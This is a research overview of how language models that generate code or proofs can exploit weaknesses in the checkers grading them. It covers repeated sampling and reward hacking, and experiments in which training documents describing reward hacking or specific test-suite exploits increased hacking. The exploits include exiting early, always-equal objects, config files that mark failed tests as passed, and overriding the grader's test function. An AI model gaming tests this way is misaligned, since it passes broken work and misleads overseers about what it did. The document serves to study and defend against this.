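# AI proposal generators that know their checkers' weaknesses from training data

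## Proposal generators, checkers and what independence means

A proposal generator is an AI system that produces candidate work, such as computer programs, mathematical proofs, engineering designs or plans. A checker accepts or rejects those candidates. It may be a set of automated tests, a program that verifies proofs, a physics simulator or another AI model. Engineers combine the two because checking work often takes far less effort than producing it, and a reliable checker lets people use the output of a system they do not fully trust. Programming tools and the training of new models commonly use this arrangement, and several proposals for controlling very capable AI depend on it.

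People describe checkers' flaws publicly in bug reports, research papers, forum threads and source code comments. Most of today's proposal generators are large language models trained on vast collections of such text, so a generator's training data can include descriptions of its checker's weaknesses. How strongly an acceptance still indicates a good proposal then depends on how often the generator produces bad proposals that the checker passes, and on whether training on those descriptions made this more frequent.

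### Code and a test suite

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A test suite runs the function on a few lists and accepts it if every output matches the programmer's known answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a model-written solution to this task that also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but failed a longer suite that included decimals.

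A bad proposal that the checker passes is a false accept (most papers say "false positive"). A rejection does little harm because the model can try again. Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems. They drew at least 200 solutions per task, used the original HumanEval tests as the checker, and ran an extended test suite on the solutions that passed. More attempts made a pass more likely but didn't make a passing program more likely to be right. Weaker models had a larger share of false accepts among their passes. When a false accept did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, because easy tasks pass within a few tries and false accepts happen on the hard ones that remain.

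Little of this looks like knowledge of the tests. A manual review of ten false accepts found ordinary programming mistakes, such as faulty logic, an unhandled empty list, or code too slow for large inputs. The models had apparently hit gaps in the test suite by accident, although the study did not investigate whether they had seen the benchmark in training. A generator can reach a false accept in three ways: by accident, by finding a gap after working out how the checker behaves, or by recalling a gap that somebody documented. The finished program can look the same in all three cases.

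Proof checkers are software and can have bugs, so Stroebl and colleagues idealise them when they class them as "oracle" verifiers, with no false accepts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), another study of repeated sampling, likewise treats proof checkers as more comprehensive than unit tests.

### Why some proposals limit the search

Many checkers return a score instead of a verdict. The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, which draws n proposals and keeps the one the checker scores highest.

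A candidate's score reflects both its quality and the checker's error. The top scorer among a handful of candidates usually scores well because it is good, but as the number grows into the thousands, it is increasingly likely to be one that the checker overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, true quality inevitably rises at first and then falls as selection gets stricter. "Reward hacking" here means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same shift towards overrated candidates in models that control robots.

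Most remedies make selection depend less on the checker's score. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. In the robot study, with 75 candidates on 60 cases, the benefit was modest, and no single setting did best on both measures under every type of checker error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers a candidate's score where the checker is uncertain, as it tends to be for unfamiliar outputs.

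Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a version with a guarantee, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top 1% of them by score. Its expected harm is at most 100 times that of sampling directly from the base distribution, however badly the score reflects what people want. Picking from the top 10% lowers the factor to 10.

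*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) raises similar worries. It sets out a programme for AI safety built around a checker, in which an AI system's output counts as safe only if a verifier can establish that it meets a formal safety specification, relative to an explicit model of the world. The paper cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also recommends that specifications have a ceiling, so that a proposal can satisfy them completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further.

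All of these measures govern how strongly the system optimizes against the checker, not what the generator already knows when it makes its first proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* deliberately leaves open how developers produce the core AI system. It sketches an expert-level reasoning system that would learn by processing all of the mathematical and computer science literature. The paper considers this narrow training a safety feature because the system would know little about the outside world. But people publish checkers' flaws in the computer science literature, so the system could learn about them in training.

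### What a cap on draws can and cannot do

Let p be the probability that a single proposal is a false accept. One draw avoids being a false accept with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one false accept among n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. When np is small, the two sides are nearly equal. Best-of-n can return a false accept only if there is one among the n candidates, so the chance that the final output is a false accept is also at most np, whatever rule ranks the candidates.

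The operator chooses n, but p depends jointly on the generator, the checker and the task, so a rule about n gives no information about p.

In an invented example, two generators submit proposals to the same checker, which has one exploitable flaw. The checker wrongly accepts one in a million proposals from a generator with no information about the flaw, but one in a hundred from a generator whose training data described it.

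| Invented example | 1 draw | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read about the flaw (p = 0.0001%) | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Has read about the flaw (p = 1%) | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

With 100 draws, the risk is about 0.01% for the uninformed generator and 63% for the informed one. Even with a single draw, the informed generator's risk is 1%, which the uninformed generator reaches only after 10,000 draws.

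Such factors are convenient to count in bits, where one bit is a doubling. The reading multiplied p by 10,000, or about 13 bits. Choosing among 100 draws multiplies the chance of any given outcome by at most 100, or about 6.6 bits. Papers on best-of-n often quote a slightly smaller number. They usually measure how far best-of-n moves the output away from the original model with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.2 bits for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact values. The formula describes an average over outputs, and a rare output can gain more, so the worst case is the right measure for a rare false accept. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a whole family of measures, and the bound tends to log n, the full 6.6 bits, as the measure puts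 more weight on the worst case.

Taylor's guarantee similarly limits harm to 100 times what the base distribution would have caused, and MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on how that distribution is specified. If the base distribution comes from a model trained on text about the flaw, the factor of 100 applies to the 1%.

The formula's upper bound holds even if p varies from task to task (p is then the average) or the draws are correlated. It fails if the generator sees the checker's verdict after each attempt and adjusts, because p then changes from one draw to the next. It also fails during training, because each rewarded false accept makes the next one more likely.

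Even there, the starting value of np is informative. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding the answers that another language model judged to be good. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers multiplied the number of responses per training step by the rate at which the starting model produced the pattern and by the share of problems on which the judge accepted it. This product, which they call "exposure", is np with p split into a production rate and an acceptance rate.

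Without added examples of the patterns in its fine-tuning data, the model produced one in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the model's exposure would have been less than 0.03 such rewards per step, and every pattern that later took hold had at least about 70 times that exposure. Three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues then mixed the patterns into the fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and exploitation took hold in 12 of 33 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6.

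So a list of a judge's flaws is a poor guide to which ones will matter unless one also knows how often the generator produces answers that exploit each. The experiment also shows that a modest amount of training text can make a harmless flaw harmful. But that text contained the worthless answers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether prose *about* a flaw, which makes up most of bug reports and papers, has a similar effect.

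### Independence

The 1% in the invented example is alarming mainly when compared with the one-in-a-million figure. Showing that reading about the checker's weaknesses made a difference requires comparing the generator with one that has not read about them.

A generator is independent of a checker's errors if its proposals land among the false accepts no more often than those of a similar generator that never read about the checker. Write p₀ for the false-accept probability of that second, reference generator. Independence then means p ≤ p₀, and where it fails, the number of bits k = log₂(p/p₀) measures by how much. The two generators should differ in nothing except the documents about the checker. (The draws in the formula above were independent in the ordinary statistical sense, which is a different thing.)

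Copyright research offers a precedent for this kind of definition. To determine when a model's output owes too much to a protected work, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares the model with a "safe" one trained without that work. A model is "k-near access-free" if its output distribution stays within k bits of the safe model's. If the difference is measured by the worst case, every event is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be under the safe model. Vyas, Kakade and Barak note that copyright law permits accidental resemblance, as when two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem.

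Vyas and colleagues need their bound for every work in the protected set. For a checker a single event matters, the production of a false accept, and the generator may differ from the reference in every other respect. Their bound combines neatly with the one for repeated draws: the chance of a false accept among n draws is at most n × 2ᵏ × p₀. In bits the two contributions add up. The invented example has 6.6 bits from the draws and 13.3 from the reading, which together lift one in a million to a bound of 100%. (The true figure, 63%, is lower because the bound counts lucky runs with several false accepts more than once.)

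Independence is defined here more narrowly than in everyday use, because it concerns only the effect of training text about the checker. A weak generator that writes buggy code may have a p of 10% and still be independent, if the same model would do equally badly without having read about the checker. A strong generator that finds a flaw by its own analysis is also independent, as long as the reference generator would find it just as often. Its proposals may still be very dangerous to accept. A low p₀ is a separate requirement, which only a better checker or a better generator can meet.

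The definition also fails to account for information supplied in the prompt. Vyas and colleagues discuss a user who pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model prints it too, so the criterion holds trivially. Similarly, if an agent can open the checker's source code or search the web for its bug reports, the reference generator can too, and both may exploit the checker's flaws even if the training data was filtered.

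Nobody is likely to train a frontier model twice just for the comparison, so practical tests of independence have to use substitutes. However, such a matched pair does exist on a small scale. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on descriptions of invented chatbots. The two copies' data differed only in that one set included descriptions of "Pangolin", a chatbot that answers in German. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on an English prompt that named Pangolin and asked for a film review. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and, by a hidden rule, 10 points for writing in German.

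After 500 training steps, the copy with the descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time, and its average reward was 9.16. The control copy learned to write cheerful reviews, but its reward levelled off at about 0.95 and it did not find the German rule in any run. Independence clearly failed here, though the setting made failure easy because the prompt named the chatbot and the trick required no new skill. The comparison also shows that k can be hard to measure. When the control never finds the flaw, its p₀ is too small to measure, so the experiment can only put a lower limit on the number of bits.

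### Knowledge, inclination and ability

To exploit a documented flaw, a generator needs knowledge of the flaw that it can apply to the task, a tendency to use that knowledge, and the ability to construct an exploit that works. Training text can supply any of the three. The flaw's contribution to p is very roughly the product of the three corresponding probabilities. To use invented numbers, a generator that recalls the flaw half the time, acts on the memory 4% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts has a p of 1%. If it acted on the memory 40% of the time instead, p would be 10%, even with no new knowledge.

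The most obvious way a proposal generator can lose independence from its checker is by knowing the checker's weaknesses. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term "out-of-context reasoning" for acting on facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. They had in mind a model that, while being tested, recalls papers and code describing the test. They found the skill real but fragile in the models of 2023. When they trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot description, it acted on the descriptions at most 6% of the time, which they attributed to noise. With 300 different paraphrases, it did so 17% of the time. When the model had to combine facts from two separate documents, the best score was 9%. Larger models did better throughout. If the need for paraphrases carries over to ordinary training, a flaw that hundreds of people have described in their own words poses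 more of a risk than one mentioned in a single old bug report.

In the same experiments, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but the ability to act on them improved mainly with size. A model may be able to explain that submitted code can overwrite the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, and still fail to write code that does it. Worked examples close this gap between knowledge and ability faster than explanations do, and may well also make a model more inclined to hack. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues with a test harness that the model could overwrite. They first fine-tuned six models on records of problem-solving, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning,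 and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models without the fine-tuning also learned to hack, but their true performance only levelled off. Since the rates of hacking were similar, the examples seem to have affected how much performance suffered more than whether models hacked.

Training text can change a model's inclinations as well as its knowledge, because models pick up from text how AI systems behave. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents which discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can shift a model's behaviour towards or away from it. But when Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, gave models knowledge of specific exploits, the models very rarely used that knowledge until a prompt encouraged them to or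 further training rewarded it.

Both groups used synthetic document fine-tuning, which gives a model a chosen piece of knowledge by training it further on invented articles, papers and posts. Researchers can seldom remove a fact from a finished model, so they create the matched pair by adding a fact the model lacked and keeping the original model as the reference. The method's weakness is that it assumes the model learns the fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models absorb such facts and concluded that the method often, but not always, produces genuine belief. A model that doesn't use a planted flaw may be disinclined to use it or may never have learned about it, so researchers have to check that the model knows about the flaw before they draw any conclusion from its restraint.

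## Anthropic's experiment with documents about reward hacking

In January 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it more inclined to hack. Hu and colleagues took models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and trained them further on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's own model. Some documents described Claude as habitually hacking and others said it never did, but none contained an example of a hack. The team called the work preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

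### The documents and the three tests

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the documents from short lists of facts. In the pro-hacking list, Claude wants to maximise its reward above all else and hacks whenever it can. In the anti-hacking list, it puts the user's intent first and never hacks. Each list also had one fact about checkers. Anthropic's training environments were open to hacking in one fictional world and completely secure in the other. Neither list named a particular flaw.

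The pro-hacking set contained 149.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the anti-hacking set 92.3 million. The sizes differ because the team added three facts to the pro-hacking list to link seeking reward more firmly to hacking. The size difference probably mattered little, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens. Both sets used terms about hacking and machine learning about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models probably comes from the documents' claims rather than their vocabulary.

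Hu and colleagues tested the models in three settings, and in each they told the model that it had a scratchpad hidden from oversight. In the first setting, the model received everyday work requests that another model had written to include a temptation to hack. One asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a review counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its reported problems. Criteria like this are loose, so even a well-meaning model's response sometimes counts as a hack.

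The second setting measured political flattery, meaning how far the model's answers followed the user's politics. For example, a user might introduce himself as a liberal politician and then ask whether companies make too much profit.

In the third setting, the model solved simple Python exercises, and the prompt included the code that would grade its answer. A submission could exploit the grader by defining its own function called "test", which replaced the grader's version and reported a pass. Comments in the grading code described this flaw.

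### Changes in behaviour

On the work requests, hacking in the largest model rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after the pro-hacking documents, and fell to 3.5% after the anti-hacking ones. For a pretrained version of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. But the pro-hacking documents didn't raise hacking in the model labelled L, for reasons the team could not explain, and the anti-hacking documents didn't lower it in the smallest model, which strayed from the task in 10–15% of its responses.

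The documents changed the models' scratchpad reasoning more than their behaviour. After training on the pro-hacking documents, the largest model reasoned about how to get reward in 7.3% of responses, up from 0.5%, and the increase was greater in larger models. Even the anti-hacking documents raised the rate to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents that present following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward.

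The Python exercises come closest to a generator facing a test suite. Before running them, the team gave the Haiku models a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer format. The baseline model then tried to overwrite the test function in 0.02% of cases, the anti-hacking model in 0.01% and the pro-hacking model in 0.09%. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

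### The same rates over many draws

These rates are tiny for a single submission, but a generator may submit thousands. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives the chance of at least one attempt among n draws:

| Haiku model | Attempts per draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking documents | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| No added documents | 0.02% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
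| Pro-hacking documents | 0.09% | 9% | 59% | over 99.9% |

So the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 draws is about 18% for the baseline model and 59% for the pro-hacking one. The calculation assumes independent draws with a constant attempt rate. Some exercises probably elicit more attempts than others, so a batch of 1,000 draws on one randomly chosen exercise would contain an attempt less often than the table suggests. The rates are also uncertain because they are estimated from very rare events.

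All of these figures are for attempts, and a failed attempt only uses up a draw. The pro-hacking model's success rate of 0.03% gives about a 26% chance of at least one successful overwrite in 1,000 draws. A successful overwrite produces a false accept only if the submitted program is wrong. Because the baseline model never succeeded, the factor by which the documents raised the success rate can't be calculated.

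The pro-hacking model made attempts 4.5 times as often as the baseline model. This is a difference of about 2.2 bits, far less than the 13 bits in the invented example of the two generators. The baseline model would need 4,500 draws to reach the same risk of an attempt as the pro-hacking model in 1,000. The baseline is an imperfect reference because the extra training also made the models slightly worse at programming, which might give them more reason to cheat. But the anti-hacking model had the same kind of extra training and made the fewest attempts, so weaker programming is unlikely to explain the increase.

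### What survived further training

The models in the table had not yet gone through the training that turns a text predictor into a commercial assistant. Hu and colleagues tried several realistic versions of this training, some using supervised learning on example conversations and others using reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Every version reduced overwriting to zero or to within the margin of error of zero.

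A measured rate of zero is less reassuring for many draws than for a few. If the true rate were 0.001%, a test of this kind could easily miss it, yet 10,000 draws would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one attempt.

Some milder effects persisted. Models trained on the pro-hacking documents still hacked slightly more on the work requests after every version of the training, although some of these differences may be noise. The anti-hacking documents still lowered hacking after reinforcement learning but not after supervised learning. A company would normally apply both methods in sequence, which the team expected to weaken the effects further.

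A follow-up experiment tested what happens when later training rewards hacking. The models first had supervised training for helpfulness alone, after which they showed very little reasoning about reward. They then went through reinforcement learning on the work requests, with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and technically correct hacks. Hacking rose in all the models, whichever documents they had been trained on. The effect of the pro-hacking documents reappeared in the scratchpads, where models trained on them reasoned about reward substantially more often than the other models did.

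In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect on behaviour. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix holes. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints in the prompt about how to cheat. Nearly every run had learned to hack after 10 to 15 training steps, sooner and more reliably than without the documents. With or without the documents, the runs that learned to hack ended with a hacking rate of about 100%.

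This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits become established when the starting model already produces them often enough to be rewarded. Jose and Stastny attribute the faster start to both factual knowledge of the hacks and the favourable framing, but their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Later training can also undo what a model has learned from documents, and very little of it may be enough. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a fair-minded charter. After further training on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases where they conflicted. When 2% of those examples favoured profit instead, the figure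 dropped to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a model's stated opinion of reward hacking may be a poor guide to whether it hacks.

### Inclination more than knowledge

The experiment used an unrealistic amount of text. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written shortly after the experiment came out, puts the larger set of documents at roughly 112 million words, far more than a small group of people could publish about any one threat. It advises keeping only novel, non-obvious or especially horrific threats out of public discussion. Hu and colleagues also placed all the documents together at the end of pretraining, whereas real discussion of a flaw is scattered throughout a model's training data. They concluded that their results were no immediate safety concern for the models of the time.

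The Python setting is also limited as evidence about independence. The prompt showed every model the hole in the grader, and the comments explained it, so the documents could change only what a model did with that knowledge or how well it programmed. The rise from 0.02% to 0.09% is therefore best read as a change in inclination. It does not indicate how often a model would remember a hole that the prompt left out.

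### Varying what a model reads about AI from the start

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied on a larger scale whether public discussion of misbehaving AI, from science fiction to safety research, inclines models to misbehave. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material, instead of adding documents to a finished model.

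One model was trained on the ordinary text. For a second model, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI by discarding 9.3% of the web documents, and repeats of other documents replaced them. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. For one model, these described AI systems that chose a harmful or deceptive action in a high-stakes situation, and for the other, they described AI systems that considered such an action and decided against it.

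The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a scenario and offered two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning contrary to what the developers or users would want. The scenarios in 2,671 questions came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered them too. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the models had also gone through assistant training, and the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

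| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding positive examples cut misaligned choices on the article questions by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for filtering. Doing both brought the rate down to 4% before assistant training, but afterwards the combination was hardly better than positive examples alone (7% compared with 9%). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text about an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it is better prepared than one that has not encountered the situation in training.

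The positive documents had an advantage because, for each article question, about 2,800 of them described a similar scenario. The textbook results show that the benefit extended beyond those scenarios, though not necessarily far beyond this type of question. The team also tried stories about kind AI companions, which helped much less.

The results for negative documents are harder to interpret. After assistant training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. When they confined the negative documents to the last 1% of pretraining, using a tenth as many tokens, the model made misaligned choices 74% of the time before assistant training and still did so 43% of the time after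 it. Because late placement magnified the effect, the design Hu and colleagues used may overstate how much the same text would affect a model if it were spread through the training data.

It is also uncertain how long these effects last. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless tasks made models revert to their pretrained inclinations, but the team withdrew that result after repeating the test with about a hundred times more data. The main experiments did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use.

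OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, fills part of that gap. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same positive or negative documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics and programming. The models still differed in the expected direction on the multiple-choice questions, but by less. Their average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included impossible programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. For this model, then, training on general documents about good or bad AI had no clear effect on how it treated a test suite.

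Neither Hu and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues studied training documents that describe a particular checker's flaws. The Python grader had a real flaw, but the training documents did not describe it. The questions in *Alignment Pretraining* involve no checker. A typical one asks whether an AI designing its successor should pass on its own values or those in its developers' specification.

This also limits what the filtering result implies for proposal generators. Positive examples may make a model less willing to exploit a flaw, but they don't remove its knowledge of the flaw. Tice and colleagues expect filtering to remain important for some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning. To measure the effect of such knowledge, researchers need documents that describe specific exploits, like those Golechha and colleagues used.

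## The UK AI Security Institute's experiment with described exploits

Golechha and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They tried to replicate an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tests then misbehaved in unrelated situations. They found this wider misbehaviour only inconsistently. Their experiment also shows what can happen when a model reads about particular flaws in a test suite and then trains against it.

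### Documents, models and training

The team generated about 70,000 synthetic documents that described three ways to pass a Python test suite without solving the problem. A program can exit with a success code before the tests check anything, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. These documents explained specific exploits, whereas the ones Hu and colleagues used described a general tendency to hack. The team's documents neither stressed nor played down a link between hacking and misaligned behaviour.

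The institute trained four openly available models on the documents: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS models had already been trained as assistants, but the Olmo models had not. Each model went through the documents twice, about 150 million tokens in all, with no other text mixed in. The institute then trained each model briefly on instruction-following examples.

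The last stage was reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems, with a test suite vulnerable to all three exploits. The team removed easy problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could solve only about 5% of the rest. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as laying out the reasoning correctly. The prompt did not mention the exploits. The team ran this stage twice for each model, with different random seeds.

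### Knowledge and inclination before reinforcement learning

The models did learn about the exploits from the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned the exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. However, these questions already mentioned hacking, and the models may be less likely to recall the exploits when given an ordinary programming problem.

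The team then gave the models programming problems with varying amounts of hinting. When the prompt did not describe the exploits, the original models never used them, and the models that had read the documents did so extremely rarely. Most needed some encouragement to hack more often. Reading the documents therefore made the models only slightly less independent of the test suite at this stage.

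The results changed when the prompt described the exploits. The Olmo models trained on the documents generally hacked no more than the original Olmo models, which suggests that the documents had given them little besides knowledge of the exploits. The GPT-OSS models trained on the documents hacked more than their originals, even though the prompt gave both versions the same information, so the documents seem to have made these models more inclined to hack as well.

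### What reinforcement learning did with the knowledge

Both Olmo models learned to hack from the documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The team also tried a prompt that described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. Because of a configuration mistake, they tested this prompt together with the documents as well.

| Where the model learned about the exploits | Olmo 3 | GPT-OSS |
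|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Both sizes learned to hack | Neither size learned to hack |
| Prompt only | Learned to hack in most settings | Learned to hack in most settings |
| Documents and prompt | Both sizes learned to hack | Both sizes learned to hack |
| Neither | No run reported | No run reported |

Two runs per model is a very small sample, because reinforcement learning can produce different results each time. The contrast between the families is somewhat firmer than the result for any single model, since all four Olmo runs had the same outcome and all four GPT-OSS runs had the opposite one. Inability to hack doesn't explain the GPT-OSS result, because both model sizes learned to do it once the prompt described the exploits.

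With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the smaller Olmo model learned to hack from the documents but not from the prompt. This is weak evidence that documents are more effective, because the prompt told the model not to hack and the team had adjusted the training settings for the document runs to encourage exploration. One reader replied that the same model reached a 100% hacking rate within 300 steps in their own runs.

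By the end of training, a model can hack mostly out of habit. Another reader deleted the reasoning that one of the team's published models produced before its answer, and the model still hacked in 20 out of 20 samples. Examining a finished model may therefore reveal little about whether it first recalled the exploit, worked it out or found it by chance.

### The missing comparison

Golechha and colleagues trained baseline models using the same reinforcement learning but with the exploits disabled. This helps to show whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave elsewhere, but not whether the documents were necessary for learning to hack, because no model could hack in that environment. Testing that would require a run with the exploits open and neither documents nor hints, and they report no such run. The closest substitute is the earlier finding that the original models never used undescribed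 exploits, but that covers only their behaviour before reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny compared runs with and without documents, but their prompt hinted at the exploits, so the models in both groups knew about them.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Duke University, came closer in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. (This first author is not the Hu of the Anthropic experiment.) They trained models on documents about the same three exploits, then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning without hints. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the exploits, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. All four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to hack. Two mainly made the program exit early and a third mainly used the configuration file, so the documents did not determine which exploit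 a model settled on.

The researchers then showed these models' passing programs to other models as reference material for new problems. After seeing five examples from the model that favoured the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 74% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. The exploits hardly spread when the examples came from models that had only read the documents or only gone through reinforcement learning.

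This suggests that both ingredients were needed. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured how far the exploits spread, not how often the control models hacked. A control model might have learned a hack that others were unlikely to copy. For example, early exits spread much less than the configuration file, possibly because the file looks like a normal part of a test setup. The high rate for Claude Opus 4.7 also shows that a generator can pick up an exploit from a colleague's code in its prompt.

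Other evidence shows that some models need no documents to find exploits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on varied, exploitable programming tasks. They never told the models that the exploits existed, yet both found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. It also learned to replace the program that runs system commands with a dummy that always reported success.

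The hacks that appeared in this training included early exits and always-equal objects, two of the three exploits in the AISI documents. So a model's use of a described exploit doesn't prove that it learned the exploit from a particular set of documents. Nor does it prove that GPT-OSS or Kimi invented these exploits, since their original training data may well have included descriptions of them. Adding documents to a finished model's training measures only the effect of those documents, and the reference model may already have learned a good deal about test suites.

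### How prior knowledge seeds reinforcement learning

Training can reward only the exploits a model tries. Lyu and colleagues found that exploits become established when the starting model already produces them often enough. Knowledge that makes a first attempt even slightly more likely can therefore determine whether the model ever learns to hack.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a training run makes 1,000 attempts per step for 500 steps. A model that hacks once in 10 million attempts has about a 5% chance of hacking at all during the run. A model that hacks once in 10,000 attempts will hack about 50 times even if training does nothing to encourage it, and the first hack will usually come within ten steps. Yet testing this second model on 1,000 problems before training would most likely reveal no hacks. This would explain how the AISI documents could have almost no visible effect on the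 Olmo models at first and still matter a great deal later.

Most of the groups in this section used versions of a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the method scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If every attempt earns either a full reward or nothing, and m attempts out of G succeed, each successful attempt gets a score of

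√((G − m)/m).

When one attempt in a group of 16 passes, its score is √15, or about 3.9. When eight pass, each scores 1. When none or all pass, there is no difference to learn from. Training therefore reinforces a lone hack on a problem the model cannot solve honestly much more strongly than a hack among many honest solutions. This fits the AISI team's experience that harder problems produced hacking more consistently.

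The models that had read the documents learned to hack only after the team also encouraged exploration. The team enlarged the groups, which made each one more likely to contain a rare hack, and raised the limit on how much a single update can increase the probability of an unlikely choice. The need for these changes suggests that early hacks were scarce. The experiment therefore shows what documents can do under favourable settings, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary training would have the same result.

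EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has developed a technique for estimating the chance of a hack while it is still too small to observe directly. The technique steers a model towards exploits with suitable pieces of reasoning, then corrects for how unlikely that reasoning was. But early in training, its estimates of the exploit rate were too low by orders of magnitude.

Factors other than the starting rate also influence reward hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that badly specified rewards only partly explain it, and that the course of training also matters. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack* with 325 reinforcement learning runs on Alibaba's small Qwen3 models. One of their two environments let a model replace the function that ran the tests, and the other let it write a program that worked only for the example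 tests it had seen.

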